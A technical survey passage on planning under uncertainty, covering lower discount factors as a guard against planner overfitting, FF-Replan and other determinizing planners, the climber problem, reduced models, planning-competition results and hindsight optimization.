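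In 38 per cent of such datasets, B reaches the good site more often than A, and an undiscounted planner wrongly picks B. With γ = 0.2, the planner picks B only if B leads by at least three successes, which happens in 5.5 per cent of datasets. The discount helps because the differences between the routes' records are due to chance. If B really reached the good site nine times in ten, it would be worth 1.4 and A 1.1, but the planner with γ = 0.2 would choose A even with an exact model, because it would score A at 0.70 and B at 0.68.

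In machine learning, overfitting means choosing a rule that fits accidents in the data. It becomes more likely when there are more rules to choose from. Jiang and colleagues showed that a planner's discount factor controls how many policies it can choose from.

### A larger γ allows more policies

Fix the states, actions and rewards of a problem, and let the transition probabilities vary freely. Some policies are optimal for at least one set of probabilities, and these are the only policies that data about transitions could lead an exact planner to choose. Jiang and colleagues proved three facts about this set:

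- At γ = 0 it contains a single policy, provided that no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward. Transition probabilities then have no effect on the choice.
- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- For some γ below 1, the set contains nearly every policy, unless all states offer the same highest reward. With 10 states and 2 actions, it contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

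The proof of the second fact uses a slowed-down version of the world. If some policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 under the original transition probabilities, we can make every state repeat itself with probability 10/11 and otherwise behave as before. Every policy's value at γ = 0.99 is then exactly ten times its original value at γ = 0.9, so the same policy is still optimal.

For the third fact, Jiang and colleagues choose two states that the agent can never leave, one with a higher reward than the other. In every other state, the policy's action leads to the higher-reward state, and any other action leads to the lower-reward one. With γ close enough to 1, the permanent difference in reward outweighs any immediate reward. This works whatever actions the policy prescribes in those other states.

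### A bound with two opposing terms

Jiang and colleagues then bounded the planning loss. Suppose the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R (γ_eval − γ) / [ (1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ) ] + 2Rε / (1 − γ)²

where ε = √[ ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n ]

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies in the set at γ. The first term bounds the loss from planning with γ instead of γ_eval, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second term bounds the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It rises with γ because N grows and because model errors add up over a longer horizon. More data shrinks only the second term, so the γ that minimizes the bound rises with n.

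The bound is very loose. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the discount term is 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 90 times R, and no policy can earn more than 100 times R. Even with unlimited data, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the planner loses at most nine-tenths of the largest possible total reward. For the same discount factors, the bound based on value-function variation gave 4.5 when all states were within 0.5 of each other in value. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the inequality behind the discount term is exact in a trivial case but usually very loose.

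The model term is also loose. With 10 states, 2 actions, δ = 0.05, N = 1,024 and 10,000 samples of each action in each state, it is 5R at γ = 0.9 and 522R at γ = 0.99. The total bound is lower at γ = 0.9, but 95R is still too large to be a useful guarantee.

In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated the bound for ten-state problems. They report that an intermediate γ gives the lowest bound only between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples per state-action pair. By the formula, this range starts nearer a hundred samples, but the bound there is about 99R. The theorem explains why a shorter horizon could help, but only experiments can show whether it does with realistic amounts of data.

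### The experiment on random problems

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to five of the ten states with random probabilities, average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and γ_eval was 0.99. For each MDP, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions each). Each action was observed in each state an average of 2.5 times in the smallest datasets and 25 times in the largest. The planner treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and solved the resulting model exactly for eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99.

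In the problem presented as typical, planning loss fell and then rose as γ increased. Larger datasets reduced the loss and moved its minimum to a higher γ. Across all 1,000 problems, the average best γ also rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, which is an effective horizon of under three steps. The designer's own horizon in these problems is 100 steps.

Jiang and colleagues ran a related test that separates overfitting from other causes. Higher γ always gave better results when they evaluated each policy in the learned model that had produced it, but in the true problem, the same policies' results improved and then got worse as γ increased.

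Short horizons do well in random problems of this kind because each action can lead to any of several states and its effects soon fade. Lefebvre and Durand planned with exact models in similar problems and found that even planning with γ = 0 lost, on average, only about 4 per cent of the optimal value in the worst-affected state. The robot at the fork, which can never turn back, loses 90 per cent by looking too few steps ahead. A lower γ would have to prevent far more overfitting to be worthwhile for such a robot.

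Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when the planner had an accurate simulator but limited computing time. They tested UCT on RockSample, in which a robot with a noisy sensor looks for valuable rocks on a grid. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth rose as they increased the number of simulated runs from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000. Even with a correct simulator, a few thousand random runs give inaccurate estimates of what happens many steps ahead.

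The search method can also matter. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners on a simulated navigation task. When the horizon rose from 20 to 30 steps, returns fell from 2.07 to 1.59 and from 2.58 to 1.22 for two planners that sample action sequences, but only from 2.34 to 2.26 for a planner that combines sampling with a series of simpler optimization problems. This suggests that a better optimizer can sometimes make a longer horizon usable, although with 30 episodes per setting, the third planner's lead at 30 steps was statistically clear over only one of the other two.

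### Discounting as regularization

Regularization means deliberately restricting a learning method so that it fits its data less closely. Arumugam and colleagues showed that a lower γ is only one way to do this for a planner. If an engineer restricts the planner to any set of policies, then

planning loss ≤ (best value overall − best value in the set) + 2 × (largest error in the model's value for a policy in the set)

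A smaller set can raise the difference in the first bracket but can only lower the error in the second.

They tried two other restrictions. In one, the planner computed the best policy for an agent that takes a random action with probability ε at every step. On random ten-state problems, an intermediate ε worked best, and the best ε fell as the data increased. They suggest that random actions may work by making distant states less predictable, which shortens the horizon.

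The other restriction was a smaller neural network for the policy. Arumugam and colleagues learned a model of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, from 40,000 episodes, then trained policies inside that model. Larger networks kept improving in the learned model but did worse in the real simulator once the hidden layer had more than about 250 units.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a lower γ does in temporal-difference learning. This method moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. They proved that lowering γ produces exactly the same estimates as keeping γ_eval, scaling up the rewards, taking smaller learning steps and adding this penalty:

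λ V̂(s)², with λ = (γ_eval − γ) / 2γ

For γ_eval = 0.99, the penalty weight λ is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5. The penalty pulls all value estimates towards zero, so a few lucky observations influence them less.

Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and judged them by undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 worked best, and with less data, lower values generally did better. Results varied widely between robots. Lowering γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly, because the penalty applies only when the agent visits a state. Estimates for rarely visited states are therefore corrected least, even though they are the least reliable.

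Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, found a similar fault in planners that use an estimated model. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives the same policy as keeping 0.99 and assuming that, with probability 1/11 at each step, the next state comes from a fixed distribution regardless of the action. This is equivalent to adding imaginary observations to the data. An action with 10 real observations gets one imaginary observation, while an action with 1,000 gets 100, even though its estimate needs less correction. Rathnam and colleagues therefore set the amount of regularization separately for each state and action.

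Hu and colleagues interpret the same calculation as pessimism. They prove that a planner with the lower γ chooses the policy that does best if the worst possible distribution takes over with probability 1/11 at each step. Such pessimism is useful when an agent must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot test its plans. In their experiments, a lower γ helped methods that were already pessimistic when the dataset was small or covered the problem poorly. It also helped methods with no other form of pessimism when the dataset was large.

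### Horizons that vary with the model's accuracy

A single γ shortens the horizon everywhere, even where the model is accurate. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead chose the horizon state by state. Their agent uses its model to look h steps ahead, adds a learned terminal value, and uses the result to improve its value estimates.

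To choose h, the agent compares each predicted next state with the actual next state and treats the distance between them as a reward. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to estimate the total model error over the next h steps from any state. The agent averages over all horizons up to a maximum, weighting each in proportion to e^(−error/τ), where τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a horizon with an expected error of 0.1 gets nearly seven times the weight of one with an error of 2.

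Xiao and colleagues tested this in a four-room maze with a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. With a fixed horizon, the model's errors in the fourth room made learning diverge. An agent that adapted its horizon, using short ones near that room and long ones elsewhere, learned better than both the fixed-horizon agent and an agent without a model.

The horizon can also lengthen over time. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (*POMRL*, 2022) studied an agent that faces a series of related tasks and uses data from earlier ones to improve its model of the next. They propose raising γ gradually as the agent gains experience, because their loss bound falls as the number of tasks grows and as the tasks become more alike.

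### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Lefebvre and Durand argue that poor sensors are another reason to plan less far ahead. They generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and then merged states the agent could not tell apart, leaving between one and ten distinguishable groups. The Blackwell threshold tended to fall as the number of groups fell, and with only one group, γ = 0 was enough.

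This result depends on the planner treating all the states in a merged group as equally likely, whatever the agent has just done. Suppose an action gives slightly more reward now but damages a machine in a way that no sensor detects. In the merged model, the damage has no consequences, so the action looks best at every γ. A low threshold in such a model therefore doesn't show that a short horizon is safe in the real problem.

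They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With perfect sensors, agents with the longest horizon earned the most reward. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise the agents failed at every γ tested.

### Where the benefit ends

If the model is exact and the planner solves it exactly, lowering γ below γ_eval can save computing time but cannot improve the policy.

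Lowering γ also works poorly when the only reward comes late. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) calls it infeasible for long tasks with sparse rewards. At γ = 0.65, near the top of the range of average best values in the random problems, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so even a tiny error in the learned values outweighs it.

A planner that fails on distant goals may need a better objective rather than a shorter horizon. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) returns to the TwoRoom environment with a model whose prediction error matches that of Singh's corrected model, which overshot distant goals. When the planner scored plans by a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was, instead of by distance, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26 to 98 per cent, the same rate as on goals 25 steps away. With the released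 LeWorldModel, however, success using the learned score reached only 34 per cent, because the model's predictions drifted into states where the score was unreliable.

Even where a lower γ would help, the engineer doesn't know the best value in advance. Jiang and colleagues tested choosing it by cross-validation. For each candidate γ, the engineer splits the data into parts, plans with a model built from all but one part, and evaluates the policy in a model built from the part left out. After repeating this for each part, the engineer picks the γ with the highest average score. On 10,000 random problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every dataset size. Jiang and colleagues warn that the scores are biased when data is scarce, because a model built from a few observations contains too little randomness and can make a short-sighted policy look good.

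This bias matters most for rare disasters. Suppose servicing a machine costs 1, and skipping the service has a 0.01 probability of causing a breakdown 50 steps later that costs 1,000. With γ_eval = 0.99, the expected discounted damage from skipping is 6.05, so the designer wants the service. With γ = 0.9, it is only 0.05, so the planner skips the service.

Suppose the engineer has 100 records of skipped services, including one breakdown, and the estimated risk is exactly right. The engineer uses cross-validation to choose between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, splitting the records into three parts and holding out each in turn. When the held-out part contains the breakdown, the planner's model has none, so the planner skips the service at either γ and the scores are equal. When the held-out part is one of the other two, the planner with γ = 0.99 pays for the service, but the model used to evaluate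 it contains no breakdowns, so paying lowers its score. Cross-validation therefore picks γ = 0.9, and the planner skips the service even though the full dataset gave the correct risk. With 10,000 records, each part would contain about 33 breakdowns, and cross-validation would pick γ = 0.99.

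## Treating chance outcomes as certain: FF-Replan

In the machine-servicing example, the planner skipped the service when its share of the data contained no breakdown. Some planners leave out such events by design, even when they are given the exact probabilities. They determinize the problem, which means they replace each action with one or more actions whose outcome is certain, and then search for a plan that uses only these new actions.

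The best-known planner of this kind, FF-Replan, won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, although most of its rivals took the probabilities into account. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) gave the first technical description of the method in *FF-Replan* and tested it on the problems of the 2004 and 2006 competitions.

### How FF-Replan chooses actions

FF-Replan works in four steps:

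1. Before the task starts, it converts the problem into one without chance.
2. It gives the current state and the goal to FF, a classical planner, meaning a planner for problems in which every action has a certain outcome. FF returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
3. It works out which state should follow each action, stores these states in a table with the action planned for each, and starts to carry out the plan.
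4. If an action leads to a state that is not in the table, it calls FF again from that state.

FF-Replan converts the problem to a deterministic one only once, so after an unexpected outcome it plans from the new state with the same deterministic model. If a robot drops a block it was expected to hold, the new plan starts with the block on the table and uses the same model of what happens when the robot picks it up.

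Yoon and colleagues tested two conversions. The first keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, so for the delivery robot at the depot, climbing the stairs always delivers the parcel. The second, all-outcomes determinization, turns each possible outcome into a separate action, so FF can choose between "climb the stairs and deliver the parcel" and "climb the stairs and get stuck". If FF chooses the delivery, the robot still gets stuck on the real stairs one time in five.

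To see what each version maximizes, suppose the designer wants to reach the goal in as few actions as possible on average. If V(s) is the expected number of actions still needed from state s, Bellman's equation becomes

V(s) = minₐ [ 1 + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

If FF always found the shortest plan, the two versions of FF-Replan would solve these equations instead:

likeliest outcome: V(s) = minₐ [ 1 + V(likeliest next state after a) ]

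all outcomes: V(s) = minₐ [ 1 + minₛ′ V(s′) ], where s′ can be any possible next state

The most-likely-outcome version ignores accidents if they are less likely than success. The all-outcomes version plans for the best case instead of the average over outcomes, which is an extreme form of risk-seeking.

Suppose a robot can push a jammed door, which opens one time in a hundred, or walk round it in three steps that always succeed. The all-outcomes version counts the push as one action and the detour as three, so the robot pushes. A failed push leaves the robot in the same state, where the table's action is still to push, so it needs 100 pushes on average. The most-likely-outcome version assumes that pushing never works and takes the detour. But if there is no detour, it finds no plan, even though a robot that kept pushing would eventually get through.

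Neither equation describes FF-Replan exactly. It only approximates its surrogate objective, because FF looks for a plan quickly and doesn't guarantee a short one. FF estimates the distance to the goal using a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) point out in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* that FF is not an optimal planner even for problems without chance, although *POrTAL* (2025), which presents a robot planner influenced by FF-Replan, describes FF-Replan's plans as shortest paths.

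FF-Replan can also narrow the goal. Some competition goals, such as stacking all the blocks in one tower in any order, allow many solutions. FF-Replan picks one tower arbitrarily, even if another would take far fewer actions or the chosen one is impossible to build.

### Results in two competitions

The 2004 competition gave each planner 15 minutes to complete 30 trials of each problem. The winning version of FF-Replan considered only each action's most likely outcome. It reached the goal in 414 of 600 trials on the twenty problems that Yoon and colleagues list. When they later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems, it reached the goal in 532.

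Fourteen of the twenty problems involved stacking blocks or transporting boxes. A robot might drop a block or a truck might drive to the wrong city, but the planner can correct either mistake with a few more actions. The all-outcomes version succeeded in every trial of all fourteen problems, and the most-likely-outcome version did so in twelve of them. On the other six problems, the all-outcomes version succeeded in 62 per cent of trials and the most-likely-outcome version in 30 per cent.

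In the exploding-blocks problem, putting down a block can set off an explosion that destroys whatever is underneath, including the table. The safe method is to keep putting the block down on one that the final tower doesn't need until the explosion happens, and then build the tower. Nothing leads either version of FF-Replan to do this, because the likeliest-outcome version ignores the explosion and the all-outcomes version lets FF choose the outcome without it. The all-outcomes version succeeded in 5 of 30 trials and the likeliest-outcome version in 3. Every other planner failed in all 30, even those that took the probabilities into account.

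In one tyre problem, a car can take a route with spare tyres along the way or one without. A flat tyre without a spare is a dead end. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while one competing planner reached it in all 30.

The two versions differed most on a travel problem in which the agent has to repeat an action with a very small chance of success until it works. The all-outcomes version succeeded in all 30 trials. The likeliest-outcome version treated the action as certain to fail, so it found no plan and failed every trial, as in the example of the robot at the jammed door with no detour.

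Yoon and colleagues ran both versions of FF-Replan on the nine domains of the 2006 competition, although it was not an official entrant. A domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of action, and each of these had fifteen problems. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each version, and the official winner, FPG, reached the goal.

| Domain | All outcomes | Likeliest outcome | FPG |
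|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 86% | 77% | 63% |
| Exploding blocks | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| Drive | 71% | 0% | 56% |
| Elevators | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| Pitchcatch | 54% | 0% | 23% |
| Random | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Schedule | 51% | 0% | 54% |
| Tireworld | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| Zeno | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Average | 77% | 41% | 54% |

The all-outcomes version had the highest average, but the most-likely-outcome version, which had won in 2004, did worse than FPG. Yoon and colleagues do not explain its zeros in 2006, but the cause may be the same as for its failure on the travel problem. In drive, for example, a car has to wait at red lights. If a red light is more likely than not to stay red for another step, waiting never helps in the planner's model.

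Success rates also don't show how long FF-Replan took to succeed. In pitchcatch, where the agent has to catch balls of certain types, the all-outcomes version averaged 588 actions in successful trials, compared with 20 for FPG. FPG succeeded less than half as often, perhaps mostly on easier problems, so the averages are not directly comparable. In the blocks domain, however, a planner called FOALP succeeded in every trial with an average of 37 actions, while the all-outcomes version averaged 73.

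One reason may be that FF can make plans that rely on actions failing. In 2004, FF sometimes found plans faster with all outcomes than with only the most likely ones, although it had more actions to consider. Yoon and colleagues suggest that it was using failures as shortcuts. For example, moving a block to the table normally takes two actions, but a failed attempt to pick it up can put it there in one. If the pickup succeeds when the plan is carried out, FF-Replan has to make a new plan.

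Five of the nine domains in 2006 had possible dead ends, yet the all-outcomes version did best or tied for best in three of those five. Yoon and colleagues credited its speed on large problems, but also found that the problems were easier than they looked. Explosions mattered less than in 2004, and many Tireworld problems did not require a careful choice of route. On those that did, FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky with flat tyres. They concluded that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning with chance, and suggested that organizers design some problems on which a replanner does badly.

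### The climber problem

*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) uses a very small problem called climber to show how determinization fails. The blogger treszkai retells it in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*. A person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If they call for help, someone is certain to put the ladder back. If they climb down without it, they have a 40 per cent chance of falling and breaking their neck.

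Calling for help and then using the ladder takes two actions, while climbing down without it takes one. The most-likely-outcome version climbs because it treats the most likely result, a safe descent, as certain. The all-outcomes version also climbs because it can choose the safe descent as a separate action. If the designer wants the person to get down alive, climbing succeeds with probability 0.6 and using the ladder with probability 1, so the planning loss is 0.4.

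Replanning cannot reduce this loss, because the only event that would trigger it is the fatal fall.

If the chance of a fatal fall were 51 per cent, the most-likely-outcome version would treat death as certain and call for help. The all-outcomes version would climb even if the chance were 99 per cent.

### Which problems defeat a replanner?

Little and Thiebaux called a problem probabilistically interesting if determinizing it loses information that the planner needs. In treszkai's summary, such a problem meets three conditions:

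- At least two paths lead from the start to the goal.
- Where the paths separate, the agent's choice of action changes the probability of following each one.
- Somewhere on the way to the goal, the agent can choose between two actions that could both still lead there, but one is more likely to end in a dead end.

The climber problem meets all three conditions. Ordinary block stacking does not, because a dropped block is never a dead end. A problem also fails the last condition if every action is equally dangerous, since a planner that uses the probabilities then has no safer choice. It also fails if the dangerous actions can never lead to the goal, because a planner searching for a route to the goal would not choose them.

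A planner that determinizes can still do well on problems that meet these conditions, depending on how it determinizes. Some determinizations solve the climber problem correctly, and Pineda and Zilberstein found one that gives the best policy for a well-known tyre problem that also counts as probabilistically interesting. Treszkai's claim that a determinizing planner will do worse than a probabilistic planner on any such problem is therefore too strong.

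The conditions also concern only whether the agent reaches the goal. If the designer cares about cost, a replanner can do badly even without dead ends. *POrTAL* gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that may be on a desk or a kitchen table. The best plan is to check the table on the way to the desk, but a planner that assumes the cup is in the most likely place will usually go to the desk first and may have to walk back.

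Suppose the desk is 10 metres from the robot, and the kitchen table is 5.5 metres from both. The cup is on the desk with probability 0.6 and otherwise on the table. The robot always finds the cup, whichever place it checks first. If it checks the table first, it travels an average of 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 11 = 8.8 metres. If it goes straight to the desk, it travels an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15.5 = 12.2 metres, or 39 per cent more.

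### Charging for luck

One repair keeps the all-outcomes determinization but penalizes unlikely outcomes. An outcome with probability p gets a penalty of −ln p, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. In the climber problem, the safe descent has a penalty of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. Calling for help and using the ladder are both certain to work, so their total penalty is 0, and the planner chooses to call for help.

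Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan is the single sequence of actions and outcomes most likely to happen exactly as planned. The choice of plan now depends on the probabilities, but the planner still doesn't add up the probabilities of the different ways an action can succeed.

Suppose a traveller has to cross a river to reach a town. A ferry lands at one of three piers with equal probability, and each pier has a road to the town. A traveller who swims is equally likely to reach the town or drown. Each landing has a cost of −ln(1/3) = 1.10, while a successful swim has a cost of −ln(1/2) = 0.69. The planner therefore chooses to swim, even though swimming succeeds half the time and the ferry always succeeds.

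The penalty is also too high for actions that the agent can safely repeat. Opening the jammed door adds −ln 0.01 = 4.6, so the planner chooses a jump with an even chance of death, even though the agent could keep pushing until the door opened. Because actions with certain outcomes add no penalty, a plan with a thousand of them scores the same as a plan with one. A designer who also cares about length has to add a penalty per action and decide how much risk to accept to save a step.

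*Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) uses the all-outcomes method for a robot that is still learning what its actions do. The method's optimism is useful here because it leads the robot to try actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. But it also leads to bad policies when the useful outcomes are rare, so the planner can penalize unlikely outcomes more heavily.

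### Planning for surprises in advance

Another repair is to plan for likely surprises before acting. RFF, the planner that won the 2008 competition, starts with a plan like FF-Replan's and looks for states that chance could lead to but the plan doesn't cover. It plans for some of these states too, and repeats this until the probability of leaving the covered states falls below a limit the designer sets.

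For example, if each action in a ten-step plan has a 10 per cent chance of an unexpected outcome, the plan has a 65 per cent chance of failing to run as written. With a limit of 20 per cent, RFF would have to add plans for unexpected states until the chance of failure fell within that limit.

The limit controls how often the agent must replan. It does not directly maximize the chance of success or minimize the cost, since each added plan still comes from a determinized problem. In the climber problem, no plan can cover the state after a fatal fall, so a plan to climb has a 40 per cent chance of leaving the covered states. With a limit of 10 per cent, the planner would detect this danger, but it would still need a way to switch to calling for help.

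Yoon and colleagues proposed two further fixes. One replaces the outcomes that FF chooses with randomly sampled ones, and the other uses FF-Replan only to complete simulated runs after each possible first action. A prototype of the simulation method did much better than FF-Replan on the 2006 exploding blocks problems.

### Keeping some of the chance outcomes

A planner can also keep some of the original probabilities. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, divide each action's outcomes into primary outcomes, which the planner always considers, and exceptions, which it considers at most k times per run. Until it has counted k exceptions, the planner uses the true probabilities of all outcomes. After that, it assumes that only primary outcomes can occur and scales up their probabilities so they add up to 1.

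FF-Replan's most-likely-outcome version has one primary outcome per action and k = 0. With k = 1, a planner facing the climber problem would include the fatal fall at its true probability of 40 per cent, and would call for help if the penalty for death were large enough.

But k = 1 isn't always enough. Suppose a car with one spare tyre has to make five moves along a road where it can't turn back, and each move has a 20 per cent chance of causing a flat tyre. A planner with k = 1 allows for one flat tyre, which the spare can fix, but not a second, so it rates the road as completely safe, although the chance of two or more flat tyres is 26 per cent. After the first flat tyre, the planner replans and accounts for the risk of another, but the car has already used its spare.

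A larger k makes the planner consider more states but does not guarantee a better plan. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) note that one can construct problems in which raising k makes the plan worse, much as deeper search can lead to worse moves in some games.

Pineda and Zilberstein's method replans by a fixed rule, so they can calculate its expected cost in the original problem, including the effect of every replan. In 2019, they used this to compare reduced models of a racing problem. A car moves on a grid, and the goal is to finish in as few moves as possible. At each step, the car can change its speed by one unit in each direction, but it sometimes slips and doesn't accelerate, or accelerates in a slightly different direction from the one intended.

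They tried the possible choices of one primary outcome and of up to two, treating symmetrical actions alike, and kept the best choice in each case. The table shows how much higher the cost was with these two choices and with the all-outcomes method than with the optimal policy. All the reduced models had k = 0.

| Track | States | Best single outcome | Best with up to two outcomes | All outcomes |
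|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9% | 5% | 127% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28% | 7% | 119% |
| Large | 24,587 | 49% | 12% | 103% |

On the large track, keeping only one outcome made the race 49 per cent longer, even with the best possible choice of outcome. Keeping a second outcome and averaging over the two removed about three-quarters of that increase.

The all-outcomes method more than doubled the number of moves on every track. Pineda and Zilberstein explain that when the car tries to keep its speed constant, it still has a small chance of accelerating in any direction. An all-outcomes planner can therefore produce a plan that never deliberately accelerates and relies on these errors to carry the car to the finish. They add that penalizing unlikely outcomes more heavily can reduce this problem.

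### Choosing which outcome to keep

The most likely outcome is not always the best one to keep. In Triangle Tireworld, which Little and Thiebaux introduced, a car must cross a triangular road network and may get a flat tyre on any move. Only some places have spare tyres, and only one route has them at every stop. Pineda and Zilberstein ran 50 trials on each of ten problems of increasing size.

When the planner assumed the car would never get a flat tyre, it succeeded in 30, 10 and 4 trials on the three smallest problems and in none on the other seven. When it assumed a flat tyre after every move, it succeeded in all 50 trials on nine problems. It succeeded in 28 trials on the largest problem and ran out of time in the rest.

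The pessimistic assumption is false, but it makes the planner take the route with a spare at every stop, which is also the best route in the real problem. Here again, a surrogate objective gives inaccurate values but the right choice. Assuming the worst is not always a good strategy, however, and Pineda and Zilberstein warn that it would work poorly on the racetrack.

They found no simple rule for choosing the outcome, so in the 2017 paper they proposed learning which one to use. The engineer chooses a determinization by how well it performs on small problems under the original probabilities, then uses it on larger problems of the same kind. The designer's objective therefore affects the choice of model, even though the planner still treats chance outcomes as certain.

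In Triangle Tireworld, this works because the same assumption is best at every problem size. It could fail if large problems contain a danger that small ones lack. Where no determinization is good enough, their planner, FF-LAO\*, can use the true probabilities for the first k exceptions and call FF for the rest of the plan. They report that it outperformed leading planners on several competition benchmarks.

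### Replanners in recent competitions and systems

*An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* (Geißer, Speck and Keller, 2019) explains that competition organizers responded to FF-Replan's success by including more probabilistically interesting problems. PROST, a planner based on the search method UCT, won in 2011 and 2014, and a version called PROST-DD won in 2018. These planners also determinize, but only to get starting estimates of how good each action is. They then improve the estimates by simulating the original problem with its chance outcomes, so a false assumption in the determinized problem won't necessarily decide the final choice.

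In *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*, Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024) tested a newer replanner on twelve domains from the 2011 and 2014 competitions. GurobiPlan replaces each random quantity with its average instead of its most likely value. If a tyre goes flat with probability 0.4, the model gives the car 0.4 of a flat tyre. This gives the correct expected total reward if that reward is linear in the random quantities, but a real car never has 0.4 of a flat tyre, and it either reaches a dead end or doesn't.

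With five seconds per decision, PROST scored higher than GurobiPlan in most domains, and the gap was especially large in domains with avoidable dead ends. In the scores below, 0 is the better result of acting randomly or doing nothing, and 1 is the best result any tested planner achieved on that problem.

| Domain | GurobiPlan | PROST |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Navigation | 0.37 | 0.96 |
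| Academic advising | 0.79 | 0.38 |

In academic advising, a student has to pass certain courses, and passing the prerequisites first improves the chances of passing them. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that GurobiPlan did better here because it helps to reason backwards from the required courses, a strategy that a search that simulates forwards may not discover. Both planners' scores varied widely between problems in this domain, so the size of GurobiPlan's advantage is uncertain.

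They left FF-Replan itself out of the comparison, partly because newer competition problems can have too many outcomes to list. If a fire can spread independently to each of 100 areas, a single step has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, and the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan would need a separate action for each.

The 2023 competition used mostly problems with continuous quantities, such as temperatures and speeds. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that DiSProD won. This planner carries approximate probability distributions forward from step to step instead of treating one outcome as certain. DiSProD's team was the only one of four qualifying teams to complete a final submission that the organizers could evaluate, so the planner competed only with the organizers' baseline planners.

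One of those baselines, JaxPlan, ran without replanning in the competition. Gimelfarb and colleagues later let it replan after every action, and it then matched or beat DiSProD in all seven domains they tested with five seconds per decision. JaxPlan samples chance outcomes instead of fixing them in advance, so this is evidence for replanning rather than for determinization. In their tests, JaxPlan did well where an action could correct earlier mistakes, but tended to do worse than PROST where dead ends were possible.

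Determinization with replanning is still a reasonable choice when mistakes are easy to recover from. *Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (2024) uses it to guide drivers to a free parking space. The planner assumes the most likely future and makes a new plan if, for example, another car takes the space. Driving to the next street takes little time, so a wrong guess usually causes only a short delay. The paper describes the problem as often "probabilistically uninteresting".

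Other planners use a determinized problem only for facts that also hold in the original problem. Every successful run of the original problem is also a possible plan in the all-outcomes version, so if that version has no plan from some state, that state is a dead end. If every plan in it includes picking up a key before opening a door, so does every successful run of the original problem. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) proves that such necessary steps, called landmarks, keep their order in the original problem. Its planner finds landmarks with classical methods and uses them to guide a search that accounts for the probabilities.

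## Averaging over futures as if each were known

FF-Replan plans for one convenient future. Hindsight optimization runs the same kind of fast deterministic planner on many futures, sampled using the true probabilities. Engineers had already used the method for scheduling when *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applied it to planning problems with goals.

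A hindsight planner chooses each action in five steps:

1. It samples a set of futures. Each future fixes in advance the outcome that every action would have in every state at every step, up to the horizon.
2. For each available action, it lists the states that could come next.
3. From each of those states, it finds the best plan for each sampled future, as if that future were known.
4. It averages the values of these plans, weights the possible next states by their true probabilities, and picks the action with the highest result.
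5. It carries out that action, observes what happens and starts again.

In the climber problem, this gives the right answer. No plan can help after a fatal fall, so climbing down without the ladder scores 0.6, its true chance of success, and calling for help scores 1.

### Swapping the average and the maximum

Let R(F, π) be the total reward that policy π earns in future F, starting from state s. The true value of the state and its hindsight value are

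V(s) = max_π E_F[ R(F, π) ]

V_hind(s) = E_F[ max_π R(F, π) ]

The true value is computed with a single policy for all futures, while the hindsight value allows a different policy for each future. This makes the hindsight value much easier to compute, because each maximization is a deterministic planning problem.

The hindsight value is never below the true value. In each future, the best policy earns at most as much as the best plan for that future, so its average over all futures, V(s), is at most V_hind(s). The two values are equal only if a single policy is best in every future that can occur.

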